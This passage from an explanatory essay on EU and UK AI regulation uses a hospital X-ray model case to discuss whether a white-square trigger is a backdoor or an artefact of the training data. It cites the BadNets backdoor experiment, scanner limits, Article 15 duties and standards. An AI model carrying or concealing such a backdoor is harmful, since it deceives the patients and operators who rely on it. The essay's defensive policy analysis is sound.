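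The hospital would learn more by testing the original checkpoint. If it already treats the square as a sign of health, the hospital's own data did not create the problem, but the publisher may have trained it on equally lopsided data by accident. A backdoor scanner might not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack, because no scanner can reliably rule out a backdoor.

The publisher's training records might show where the rule came from, but the hospital may have no right to see them. Under the amended Act, suppliers must agree in writing to give providers of high-risk systems the information and access they need. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The publisher of a checkpoint that only reads X-rays is probably exempt.

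In the meantime, the hospital can withdraw the model, have doctors reread the portable scans, and save the checkpoint and logs. Both sets of duties applied before anything went wrong, so the hospital should have tested the portable machine and checked the checkpoint's source whatever the cause. Finding the cause still matters because other hospitals may be using the same checkpoint.

Article 15 would not apply if the hospital had begun using the system before 2 August 2028 and never significantly changed its design, but a hospital that counted as a public authority would still have to comply by August 2030. The Commission can limit Article 15 for medical devices if the law on those devices gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify when. Article 55 and SB 53 would not apply to the hospital in either version of the story, because they concern developers of far more capable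 models.

### Duties without agreed tests

Critics can fairly object that words like "appropriate" and "adequate" mean little without an agreed way to test a system. The hospital could not know in advance whether it had done enough, and an inspector would have no agreed threshold for compliance.

The EU partly accepts this, since the Omnibus gives late standards as one reason for the delay. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity among them, and cybersecurity can't be measured by testing a system on a sample of ordinary scans.

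Some organisations have tried to turn the rules into checks. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. An inspector can answer these quickly, but a "yes" shows only that the tests took place, and the dishonest trainer in the BadNets experiment could have supplied many good test reports.

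Formal standards would carry more weight, because a company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies meet the AI Act and existing product law together. It also confirms that a high-risk system can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements.

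Britain began with a voluntary code for AI cybersecurity. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos gives example scenarios and practical solutions, and explains that the code will be the basis for ETSI TS 104 223, a global standard from a European standards body.

Standards can require companies to sign checkpoints, record where data came from and hire outside testers, and an inspector can verify each step. But researchers have no reliable test for the absence of a backdoor, so standards can't supply such a test. The hospital would gain most from a standard that led publishers to keep and share their training records, because those could show whether lopsided data produced the rule about the white square or somebody added it.
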